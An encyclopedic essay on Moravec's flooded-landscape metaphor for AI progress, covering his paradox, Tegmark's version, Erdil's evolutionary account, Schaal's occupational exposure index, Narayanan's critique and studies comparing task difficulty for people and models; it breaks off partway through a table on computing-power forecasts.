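# Moravec's landscape of human competence: the order in which machines overtake human skills

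## Moravec's picture of a flooded landscape

The landscape of human competence is a metaphor for progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1997. Each place in the landscape is a human skill, and its height shows how good people are at it. The performance of computers is water rising from the bottom. In Moravec's account, arithmetic went under first, chess and mathematical proof were next, and walking, handling objects and getting along with other people would be last. Writers on AI still use the metaphor to explain which human abilities machines have overtaken, or to guess which will follow.

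Moravec, born in Austria in 1948 and a Canadian citizen, spent most of his career at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His views on what is hard for machines go back to his graduate studies at Stanford, where his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers needed only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Moravec came to disagree while building a robot that navigated by camera. He recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) that each camera image had a million points. The laboratory's computer took seconds to touch every point once and hours to fully match the views from two eyes. Human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second.

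### The passage and its parts

Moravec describes the flood in "The Great Flood", the closing section of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* received in December 1997. The section is only a few paragraphs long, and most of the paper argues that AI advances at the pace of affordable computing power. In the journal's discussion of the paper, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson complained that it read like a chapter of a popular book and did not anticipate objections. Moravec cheerfully agreed, adding that he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them". The landscape should be read in that spirit, since Moravec did not measure any of its heights.

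Moravec represented machine ability as flat water and human ability as hilly ground. Computers are universal machines, meaning that any one of them can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Moravec therefore took their potential to extend evenly over all tasks. Human ability is uneven, strong in whatever long mattered for survival and weak in things far removed from it. The water level represents what machines can do at a given time, and universality was Moravec's only argument for using a single level.

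Moravec had sketched the same three tiers six years earlier in *The Universal Robot* (1991), with rough numerical estimates of how the average computer of the day compared with a person. The table sets those estimates beside the later labels.

| Terrain | Moravec's labels | Average computer against a person, 1991 | When the water arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowlands | arithmetic, rote memorization | a million times better (arithmetic) | from the late 1940s |
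| Foothills | theorem proving, chess playing | about equal | the 1990s |
| Peaks | locomotion, hand-eye coordination, social interaction | a million times worse (perception, movement, common sense) | by about 2047 |

Moravec illustrated arithmetic with the calculation of pi. William Shanks spent several years working it out by hand to 707 digits, which he published in 1873, but a slip made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits during a few months of testing. The estimates for the other two tiers are looser and don't include "social interaction", a peak that Moravec added in 1997 without explaining how he knew its height.

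Most people live on the peaks, which are the skills everybody has, such as walking, picking up cups and reading faces. Getting down to the lower ground takes years of training, and only a handful of people work each patch. So the early flood drove out record clerks and human calculators, who did sums for a living, but left nearly everyone else dry.

In Moravec's picture, the water had reached the foothills by 1997. He had two events in mind. In 1996 a program called EQP, running for five weeks at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Deep Blue fits the picture awkwardly, though, because its custom chips could only play chess. At that task they did the work of a general-purpose computer some 3,000 times as powerful as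 the one they were attached to. By Moravec's own figures, then, a special-purpose machine reached this level of chess well before general-purpose computers would have.

Moravec wrote that "at the present rate" the peaks would be submerged "within another half century", or by about 2047. In the same paper, he expected home computers to be powerful enough to match a brain before 2030, well before the peaks went under. His other forecasts from those years gave similar dates. The preface to his book *Robot* (1999) predicts humanlike competence in thousand-dollar computers in forty years, or about 2038. The book's abstract gives 2040 for machines that equal people and 2050 for machines that surpass them. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article for *Scientific American*, he expected robots to be only starting to rival human intelligence by 2050. He admitted in the preface to *Robot* that the book's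 schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

### Minds and arks

The flood passage deals equally with what machines will do and what people will believe about them. Kasparov told reporters he saw signs of a mind in Deep Blue. He worried at times that human players were secretly feeding it ideas, and he spoke of an "alien intelligence". Mathematicians who studied EQP's proof had a similar impression. The engineers who built Deep Blue did not claim it was intelligent, only that it had a large store of openings and endgames, carefully tuned scoring and the speed to examine 200 million positions a second.

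Moravec explained the disagreement by what each side looked at: the engineers saw the mechanism from inside, while Kasparov, who knew chess, saw the play. Machines in the lowlands had made a similar impression decades earlier, when newspapers and scientists hailed the first computers as "giant brains". Moravec thought that impression wore off partly because the computers were so obviously bad at everything else, and partly because people do long sums on paper, one small step at a time, and so can see that the work is mechanical. They can't see the steps behind a good chess move in the same way.

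Moravec therefore predicted that as the water reaches skills that more people have, more people will be in Kasparov's position, able to appreciate what the machine is doing. Once the water covers the highest peaks, he expected, machines will converse "as intelligently as any human on any subject", and it will be self-evident that they have minds. This may well be a sound forecast of public opinion, but it is a much weaker argument that the machines would actually have minds. Moravec offered no test to separate a correct impression of mind from a mistaken one, and Kasparov was mistaken when he suspected hidden human helpers.

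In the meantime, Moravec wrote, people should build "Arks" and "adopt a seafaring life!" The paper doesn't explain this further but refers readers to his book *Robot*, which was about to appear. His synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, describes a fully automated economy in which humanity enjoys a comfortable retirement. "Tame" superintelligences would support people for a while, but the long-term future would belong to "wild" ones outside human control. Reviewers gave more detail. The Globe and Mail reported that most people would draw generous pensions from birth. Analog (1999), a science-fiction magazine, described people who would tire of idleness, become "Exes", robots animated by transferred human minds, and leave for space. An ark could therefore mean a pension or a new body. In March 1999 D. Lloyd Jarmusch, the last of the peer commentators, quoted the flood passage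 and asked how one might "build or board these Arks", but the journal printed no answer.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's picture of the flood is related to his older and better-known paradox, that tasks which are hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he observed that programmers could fairly easily bring computers up to an adult's level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. For example, by 1991 Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the hundred best chess players in the world, provided that somebody typed in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chessmen was still, in Moravec's words, "complex and unreliable".

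Moravec explained the pattern by evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving but very little time to improve reasoning. In a later article he called people "spectacular underachievers" at longhand calculation and "veteran overachievers" at perception and navigation. Arithmetic lies low in his landscape because people are bad at it, even though it seems to require intelligence.

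Some people who invoke the paradox make a weaker claim. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, wrote that a task's difficulty for humans "at best weakly correlates" with its difficulty for AI. His examples are multiplying ten-digit numbers, which machines could do in the 1950s, and outlining every cat in a photograph, at which they matched people only in the 2010s. A weak correlation would make human difficulty a poor guide to machine difficulty, whereas a reversal, with hard tasks easy for machines and easy tasks hard, would make it an excellent guide, because we could predict the opposite. The landscape needs something close to the reversal, or its lowlands and peaks would be in the wrong places. But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, pointed out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample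 of tasks, so it remains a generalization from striking cases.

The paradox and the flood are easy to confuse, but accepting the flood commits a person to more. The paradox is an observation about difficulty, and somebody can accept it while believing that robots will never walk well, or that they will learn to next year. The flood adds an order, with lowlands before foothills and foothills before peaks, and a schedule. The order would turn out wrong if machines became good company at dinner before they could prove a theorem, and the schedule would if no robot could clear the table in 2060.

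### Four meanings of "submerged"

A skill is submerged when machines match or beat people at it. Moravec never settled which people count or what test to use, and his paper contains four different standards.

Machines can be measured against the typical person or against the best person alive, which is the standard Deep Blue met. Moravec expected that as general-purpose computers grew more powerful, they would begin to match humans in "more common skills", the kind that nearly everybody has. The distance between the two standards can be large. Chess programs took about forty years to go from a beginner's rating of around 800 in 1956 to a champion's rating of over 2700 in 1997, and for a good part of that time they were better than the ordinary club player.

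Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the power to mimic a human mind, but he thought nobody would use them for that. He saw no reason to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial person when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, say when their "brains" sold for about $1,000. Cost also determines the shoreline of the landscape, which marks the tasks that people and machines do equally well for the same money.

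Finally, machines may have replaced people in practice, as they replaced the human calculators and record clerks. Replacement can lag far behind the other three. Narayanan notes in an essay for AI as Normal Technology that factories took forty years to switch from steam power to electricity, and that Waymo, the driverless-car company, began testing on public roads more than fifteen years ago, long before most people thought about its effect on drivers. Machines can also replace people before they can do the job as well. Telephone menus are worse than receptionists at nearly everything receptionists do, but many companies have installed them because they are cheap.

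Deep Blue beat the world's best chess player in May 1997, but it cost more than any chess club could have paid, and grandmasters continued to earn a living from the game. Whether chess was "submerged" at that point depends on the standard used. Many later disputes about AI involve the same difference in standards, with one side correctly pointing out that a machine beat experts on a test and the other correctly pointing out that the experts still have jobs.

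### Tegmark's drawing

For twenty years, the people likely to know Moravec's flood passage were those interested in robots and the far future. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought it to a much larger audience in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He quoted Moravec, said he loved the metaphor, and drew it as a map with the sea coming in. The book was a *New York Times* best seller, according to Ask A Biologist, an Arizona State University program that had Tegmark as a guest. *AI: The Great Flood* (Thompson, 2023) reprinted Moravec's text alongside Tegmark's additions, and bloggers such as Diana (2018), in a post also titled *Life 3.0*, repeated Moravec's words from Tegmark's book.

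In Tegmark's caption, height stands for how hard a task is for computers, whereas Moravec had used it for how strong humans are at the task. Tegmark also added a critical water level at which machines could take over the design of AI. Hanson, who had argued with Moravec about the original paper in 1998, quoted this addition in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, his review of the book on Overcoming Bias.

Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, the transcript of a TED talk that Tegmark gave in 2018, describes a "landscape of tasks" and a rising sea without mentioning Moravec. The talk also omits the arks and the envoys in the foothills who report signs of mind. Instead, Tegmark advises people to avoid jobs "at the waterfront", which he says automation will soon disrupt. He also shifts between the meanings of "submerged". He first defines the height of a task by how hard it is for AI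 to do "at human level", then allows that society might choose to keep some human jobs regardless, and later asks what people are for if machines do everything "better and cheaper".

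## Why some skills are harder for machines than others

Moravec measured a skill's height in the landscape by how good humans are at it, while Tegmark's caption defines height by how hard the skill is for computers. Only Moravec's version makes a prediction that can turn out wrong, which is that machines will first master the skills humans are weakest at. In principle, somebody could measure how good people are at a skill before any machine attempts it. The prediction would have failed if machines had learned to dance before they could multiply, whereas Tegmark could have accommodated that result by placing dancing lower in the landscape.

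Tegmark's version is still useful because anyone who labels the map in advance is guessing which skills will be hard for computers, and those guesses can be proved wrong. But the definition gives no reason to prefer one guess over another.

It isn't obvious how to compare a person's strength at walking with the same person's strength at arithmetic, so Moravec compared them by computing power, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). A person doing general calculation performs at less than a millionth of a MIPS. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second, at roughly 100 instructions each, which comes to 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain at 100 million MIPS.

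On this scale arithmetic lies at least a billion times lower than seeing, which fits the landscape. Chess fits less well, because it is supposed to lie in the foothills, yet Deep Blue needed the equivalent of 3 million MIPS to match Kasparov, a thirtieth of the computing power of the whole brain. Moravec thought that hardly anyone except Kasparov could apply a brain to chess so efficiently, so the chess of ordinary players would lie much lower. A larger problem is that the scale measures how much computing a machine needs to match people using the programs of the day. A more efficient chess program would lower the height of chess even if the players stayed the same, which brings the scale close to Tegmark's definition again.

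### Moravec's evolutionary explanation

The heights have an evolutionary explanation that doesn't depend on machines, which Moravec (2000) developed in more detail in *Ripples and Puddles*. He placed social instincts, which arose over several million years of life in the wild, between the ancient skills of seeing and moving and the recent skill of calculation. Bookkeeping, arithmetic and similar procedures are at most ten thousand years old, so nobody has inherited abilities specialized for them. Clerks have to use older abilities, recognizing digits the way their ancestors recognized berries and handling a pencil like a hunting stick.

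Human brains are poorly suited to clerical work because they evolved for tasks such as foraging. A forager can afford small mistakes, such as dropping a berry, but one dropped digit makes a whole sum wrong. Foragers also benefited from noticing stray sounds and smells, which only distract a clerk. Moravec concluded that clerical work is hard mainly because people must suppress so much other mental activity to do it. He compared calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which appear only when the water is calm. Machines can calculate without that other activity. A few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator added faster and more accurately than a person.

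This explains arithmetic well but reasoning less clearly. In the same essay, Moravec granted that the deep processes sometimes help. For example, people guess the next digit in a long division from a sense of proportion, and they find proofs in geometry by seeing shapes. He expected programs built on explicit reasoning to continue to lack common sense. He placed theorem proving in the foothills in 1997, but in 2000 he assigned humanlike reasoning to the fourth and last generation of robots, after generations with the minds of lizards, simple mammals and small primates. These claims are consistent only if there is both a shallow kind of reasoning, which follows rules for symbols, and a deep kind, which draws on perception and experience.

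### Erdil's version of the theory

A skill's evolutionary age alone can't explain its height in Moravec's landscape. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, pointed out that basic communication is an old skill, but computers pass information to one another much faster than people do. In December 2024 he reworked the argument, starting from how much information a brain holds.

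The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and their strengths store what a person has learned. At one byte per synapse, they hold 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though two bits per base pair would make it 750. On either figure, the brain holds more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome, so the genome can't contain the learned connections, even in heavily compressed form. Moravec made much the same argument in 1998. He noted that an insect's genome is big enough to specify the wiring of its hundred thousand neurons, but that the few billion bits in the human genome can't specify the wiring of 100 billion.

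The genome has room only for a plan of the brain, which covers its architecture, its learning rules, and some basic instincts. Engineers train an artificial neural network by adjusting its connection strengths over many examples. In Erdil's account, evolution shaped the design of the brain's network and its training method, but the training itself happens during each person's lifetime.

Erdil next estimated how much computing that training takes. The brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second (Moravec's figure is at the lower end), and a person lives for roughly a billion seconds before the age of thirty, so growing up takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least that much computing, and they learned from far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. If their learning methods had been as good as the brain's, they would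 have beaten people at every task. They didn't, so the brain must have better methods for at least some tasks. Its methods aren't better for all tasks, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about the text.

In Erdil's theory, the brain has its best methods for skills that are old enough for natural selection to have improved them, and that helped human ancestors leave more descendants when they did them better. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it, so selection was weak until human culture took off. General reasoning is too new for selection to have improved it much.

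The argument assumes that better designs were always available. If evolution had arrived at the best possible way to see early on, another hundred million years would have added nothing. Erdil concedes this, but he takes machines' poor performance at some tasks as a sign, though not a decisive one, that brains did keep improving. This is slightly circular, because that poor performance is what the theory is supposed to explain.

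A machine can also make up for an inferior method with more data. Language evolved recently, and machines have a vast supply of text to learn from, which on Erdil's theory explains why fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots.

People still tend to guess the order wrong. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) attributes this to people being largely unaware of how complicated their own thinking is. Erdil argues that people judge a task by how far the best performers outdo everyone else. Mathematics looks hard because one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, whereas nobody thinks of metabolism as an achievement because nobody's is ten times as efficient as the next person's.

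Erdil turns this into a forecasting rule that skills with a wide gap between the median and best performers should be automated early. When a skill has mattered greatly for survival over a very long time, selection will have removed the bad brain designs and left nearly everybody with a similar, good one. The gap is then small, and a machine has a lot to match. Where selection has had little effect on a skill, aptitude varies widely and the typical brain does the job poorly. The comparison has to be between people with equal training, or the gap will partly reflect who has practiced more.

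By this rule, machines should take over research, programming, digital art and parts of management early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons late. This prediction had held up well by 2026, at least for mathematics. Working in person doesn't by itself protect a job. Erdil thinks teachers and pharmacists are more exposed to automation than mechanics because their work demands less dexterity.

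Erdil treats the gap as one signal among many, and there are obvious cases where it misleads. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so the gap is zero and the rule would put the game among the last to be automated, though it is one of the easiest to program. Professional soccer players are vastly better than most people who have played for years, but robots are still bad at soccer. Luck also widens gaps, as it does among investors. The gap is also hard to measure for a skill like walking, where "ten times better" means almost nothing, although the phrase has a fairly clear meaning for publishing theorems.

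### Schaal's index of occupations

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's theory to the whole US labor market. Schaal took over 19,000 tasks from more than 900 occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Three AI models (OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored each task 0, 1 or 2 on four factors, with 2 meaning easiest to automate.

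- Performance variance is how much workers with the same training differ at the task. A wide spread scores 2.
- Data abundance is how many digital examples of the task exist. Debugging software scores 2, and adjusting a machine by feel and sound scores 0.
- Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words. A task that needs very little of it, such as typing paper forms into a spreadsheet, scores 2.
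- The algorithmic gap is the advantage that the brain's methods have over a machine's. A small advantage scores 2.

An occupation's exposure is the average of these scores over its tasks, with tasks that O*NET lists as core counting double. For example, a job with one core task averaging 1.5 and one minor task averaging 0 would have an exposure of (2 × 1.5 + 0) / 3, or 1.

Online merchants ranked as the most exposed, followed by logistics analysts, graphic designers, market research analysts and pharmacy technicians. The least exposed were riggers, power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, refractory materials repairers (who mend furnace linings) and oil and gas roustabouts. Among broad categories, management, technical fields and the sciences were the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed.

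Schaal compared the results with earlier indices and found the closest match, a correlation of 0.72, with a 2024 index by Eloundou and colleagues that rated whether access to GPT-4 could halve the time a task takes. Most indices made before language models, including Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates, correlated negatively with Schaal's, although an older measure based on AI patents agreed with it. Schaal interprets the disagreement as a real change in which work can be automated. It also shows how quickly an index can become outdated when it is based on what machines can do at the time, a problem Schaal hoped to avoid by starting from theory.

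The index applies Erdil's theory but doesn't test it. Schaal told the models that a wide spread in performance suggests evolution hasn't optimized the brain for a task. The instructions gave plumbing repairs as an example of work in which the brain keeps a large advantage, and software documentation as an example of work in which it has almost none. A model that followed them would rate plumbers low and software work high whether or not Erdil is right, and Schaal acknowledges that the examples may have anchored the scores. The models also rated performance variance from a short description of each task, whereas the theory is about how much real workers differ. The instructions' example of a high-variance task, designing trading strategies for financial markets, seems mistaken, because luck may explain much of the spread in returns.

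Agreement between raters is also weak evidence that the scores are right. The scores from o4-mini and Claude correlated at 0.81, but models that learned from similar text can make the same errors. The index by Eloundou and colleagues covers the same O*NET tasks and relies partly on ratings by GPT-4, so the 0.72 is better evidence that the method is repeatable than that it is right. Eloundou and colleagues checked AI ratings against human ones, but Schaal did not do this for the new scores. Gemini scored only about 60 percent of the tasks and gave high exposure scores to almost any job with "technician" in its name, which probably explains the result for pharmacy technicians. Finally, the tacit knowledge scores were negatively correlated with those for the other three factors, so they partly cancel out in an equally weighted average.

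### Narayanan's objection

In a January 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan offered a simpler explanation, arguing that the paradox reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting. He sorted tasks into four categories.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is | playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | searching the web | picking hit songs, predicting stock prices |

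Researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Programmers handle the easy ones every day without remark, and the hard ones see so little progress that few serious researchers take them up. The tasks that look like a paradox are those that are easy for only one of the two, such as soccer for people and web search for machines.

Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each box. Half of the tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and so are half of the tasks that are hard for people. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is therefore zero. If researchers ignored the two boxes where tasks are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task would be easy for one and hard for the other, and the correlation would be −1. If they noticed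 5 of the 25 tasks in each of those two boxes and all of the rest, the correlation would still be (5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / (30 × 30), or about −0.67.

So selection alone could create the paradox. It is unclear whether it did, because nobody knows how many tasks are in each box or even how to count them.

The objection weakens the paradox more than it weakens the flood metaphor. When Narayanan calls a task hard for machines, he means that they do badly at it in absolute terms, but a skill is submerged as soon as machines do as well as people. Most people are terrible at predicting stock prices, and it isn't hard to write a program that matches them.

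The same reply works for his mathematical example, the thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved to be NP-complete. One is to decide whether there is a route through a given set of cities shorter than a given length. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think, though no proof, that no program can solve every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time. But people can't either, and a program designed to find a fairly short route will easily beat a person with a map and a pencil. Machines overtook people at this task long ago, which puts it on the low ground in Moravec's landscape.

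Tic-tac-toe is harder to accommodate. People play it perfectly, so it should be a peak if height means human strength. It is low ground only if height means the amount of computing a skill takes, as on Moravec's MIPS scale, which is already halfway to Tegmark's definition. Defining height this way can keep the landscape out of Narayanan's boxes, but it makes the landscape somewhat less able to predict anything.

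Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. When Moravec called it easy in 1988, he was thinking of programs like STRIPS, a 1970s planner that could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs succeed in closed domains such as chess, where someone can write down all the rules, but fail in open ones such as law or medicine. IBM's Watson likewise gave excellent demonstrations but poor results in practice. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which even believers in the paradox count as hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that machines may not be able to learn abstract reasoning separately from the older abilities that underlie it.

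Moravec would have agreed with much of this, since in *Mind Children* he called reasoning a thin veneer that works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. Language models offer a better reply, because they learn mostly from text and have no experience of walking or grasping. AI systems have nevertheless solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Wang, Insulla and Montanari note in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026). This counts against the idea that abstract reasoning has to rest on bodily experience, though it doesn't refute Narayanan about law, because mathematics is a closed domain in his sense.

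Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) provide some direct evidence on whether the later abilities depend on the earlier ones. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, they tested 230 models that handle both images and text on 12 abilities from developmental psychology. The models did better at abilities that children acquire late, such as working out what somebody wants, than at early ones, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists. Their scores on the late abilities also didn't correlate with their scores on the early ones that are supposed to support them. Machines may therefore be able to acquire the late abilities without the early ones. But the researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts in the test questions. If so, the models' good scores may not carry over to open situations, as Narayanan would expect. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like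 A Child* (2025) discusses the view that this lack of connection between simple and complex abilities causes both Moravec's paradox and the unreliability of current models.

Narayanan suggests that feedback, rather than biology, may be what matters. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, but nobody can tell a program quickly and accurately which of a million legal arguments are good. This explains the difference between chess and law very well, but not the rest of the landscape. A robot that falls over gets feedback as clear as checkmate, yet machines mastered chess long before they could walk well. Machines also learned fluent English without that kind of feedback, from an enormous number of examples. Feedback seems to fit within Erdil's theory as another source of training data, since a program that can check its own attempts can produce as many examples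 as it needs.

Narayanan's last example is computer vision, once a standard case of something easy for people and hard for machines. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012. The main ideas dated from the 1980s, but the improvement came only when researchers ran them on graphics chips. He warns that people who feel safe because robotics is "hard" could get a similar surprise. That is a fair warning to anyone who treats the paradox as a permanent barrier. Moravec, however, always said that machine vision needed more computing power. Machines also learned to outline cats in images long after they could multiply, as he expected.

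### Comparing difficulty item by item

The fair test that Narayanan found missing would plot how hard each task in a sample is for people against how hard it is for AI. Several groups have done something similar with puzzles and exam questions. They mostly report a correlation, which is 1 if people and machines rank the items in the same order of difficulty, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are reversed.

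Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the paradox. They gave people and three leading models of 2026 the same 100 puzzles, 20 each from five families: arithmetic, mazes, placing rooks on a board, Minesweeper and Sudoku. They measured difficulty for people by the time taken to reach a correct answer, and for each model by the amount of text it produced while reasoning. Within a family, the same puzzles tended to be harder for both people and models, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people but the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models but easier than average for people.

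Both results can be true because each family of tasks has its own general level of difficulty, which can differ between people and models. A complicated sum is harder than a simple one for both, but sums as a group are among the hardest tasks for people and among the easiest for models.

The finding is a partial answer to Narayanan. People and models could solve all these puzzles reliably, so the puzzles belong to the supposedly uninteresting category of tasks that are easy for both. The reversal appeared even though Wang and colleagues chose the puzzles for a different purpose, to see how people and models pick among several correct answers. But it depends on only five families of puzzles, and mainly on arithmetic and mazes, so a different choice of puzzles might remove it. Time and length of reasoning are also different quantities, and a model may write at length for reasons that have little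 to do with difficulty.

Other comparisons between kinds of task have found a positive correlation between human and model performance. In *HUME* (2025), the correlation was 0.52 across 19 combinations of language task and language. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that handle images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 from Colombia, Canada and Germany. Tasks that were harder for the children were generally harder for the models too, and the more capable models followed this pattern more closely. The main exceptions were vocabulary, where the models did very well, and mental rotation, where they had to tell a turned shape from its mirror image and did little better than guessing.

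These positive results are hard to reconcile with the finding by Li, Gao and colleagues that models are worst at what children learn first. The conflict may arise because Li, Gao and colleagues ranked abilities by the age at which children acquire them, while the other group ranked them by how many children answered correctly. With six tasks in one test and twelve abilities in the other, a few unusual items could also explain the difference.

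Within a single kind of task, questions that are harder for people are usually harder for models too, but the correlation is often weak. *RIDE* (2025) covers 2,000 competition mathematics questions and 35 models. The models were less accurate on questions that rank as harder for people, with a correlation of −0.52 between difficulty and accuracy. Tan and colleagues compared models with children and found mostly small positive correlations in how difficult individual questions were for each. Children were relatively better at addition, for instance, and the models at fractions.

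In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied item response theory to the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions. This method, taken from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model of ability θ has a chance of 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−β)) of correctly answering a question of difficulty β, which is one half when the two are equal. Kordi and colleagues then compared these difficulties with indicators of difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of steps in a solution. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of steps in another. The low correlations may partly reflect poor measures of human difficulty, since a long answer,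 for example, isn't necessarily a difficult one.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used better human data. Its questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English tests and the SAT, the American college admission test. Each question's difficulty was based on real students' answers, with more than 300 students per medical question. Over 20 models judged how hard the questions were, and their judgments correlated with the students' results at only 0.28 on average, ranging from 0.13 in medicine to 0.41 in SAT mathematics. The questions the models got wrong were an even worse guide to what students found hard, since many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models. The models' judgments also agreed with one another more than with the students' results.

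How closely the order of difficulty for models matches the human order seems to depend a good deal on the subject. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites earlier work in which models simulating students kept much of the human order, but to very different degrees across subjects and tests. Grading may follow a different pattern. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports no reliable link between how well human graders agree on a short-answer question and how well models grade it.

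These results fit Erdil's weak correlation better than a general reversal. Within one kind of problem, questions that are harder for people are often somewhat harder for machines too. Moravec's landscape is about the order between kinds of problem, such as sums and mazes, and the evidence on that order is limited and mixed. None of these tests covered the landscape's peaks, such as walking, lifting a cup or holding a conversation.

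Such comparisons may become harder to make as models improve. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) points out that when a model gets nearly everything right, its results vary too little to show which questions are difficult for it. Tan and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for two commercial models because both correctly answered every mathematics question the researchers had kept. One way to avoid this problem is to measure the length of a model's reasoning, as Wang and colleagues did, because a model that always succeeds may still need more steps for a maze than for a sum.

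## What makes machine ability rise

The water in Moravec's metaphor is "advancing computer performance". He meant this almost literally, because he thought AI improved because computers became faster and cheaper. Tegmark added a second cause, which becomes the main one once machines can design AI themselves. Anyone can calculate a schedule from Moravec's cause, and most of the period it covers has now passed, but the data on Tegmark's cause is much newer.

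### The computing power of a brain

The schedule's target is the computing power of a human brain. Moravec put the retina at 1,000 MIPS and estimated that the 1,500-cubic-centimeter brain is 100,000 times larger. He multiplied the two to get 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He started from the retina because scientists understand its function fairly well and robot vision programs do something similar.

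The weak step is scaling from the retina to the brain. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, but anatomists put its area at about eleven square centimeters. With that area and Moravec's thickness, the brain would be only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and the target would drop to about 3 million MIPS.

The first of Moravec's two checks on his estimate of the brain's speed used memory. At one byte per synapse, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Computers had kept to about the same ratio throughout their history, because customers spent their next dollar on whichever was short, memory or speed.

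Moravec's second check was Deep Blue. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so he equated Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second with about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He took Deep Blue's near parity with Kasparov as support for that estimate. This is a weak check, because he had no independent measure of how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, an efficiency of 1/300 would have seemed just as plausible as 1/30.

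### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI disappointed nearly all its funders between 1960 and 1990, even though computing power in general grew a hundred-thousandfold. Moravec argued that this did not contradict the idea that computing power drives AI, because AI researchers never got the extra power. The typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brain of an insect.

According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), the amount AI laboratories spent on a computer fell as fast as computers improved. In the mid-1960s, when the US government was alarmed by Sputnik, they used computers costing $10 million. They made do with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Each was about as fast as the one before. By 1990, 1 MIPS cost $1,000 and prices had no further to fall, so researchers began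 to benefit from better hardware. Their programs had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

Moravec matched these numbers to what robots could do. A computer with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, 10 MIPS could guide a missile by tracking patches of gray, and 100 MIPS could keep a van on a road. Programs running at 10 MIPS took about an hour to find an object in clutter, which suggested that the task needed 10,000 MIPS. Learning also became more useful as computing power grew. Programs that read printed text used hand-built detectors for the parts of letters at 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples at 100 MIPS.

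The date depends on the gap between 500 MIPS and 100 million MIPS, a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings. Moravec reported that the doubling time had fallen from two years in the postwar period to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

| Doubling time | Years needed from 1998 | Date of arrival |
|---|---|---|
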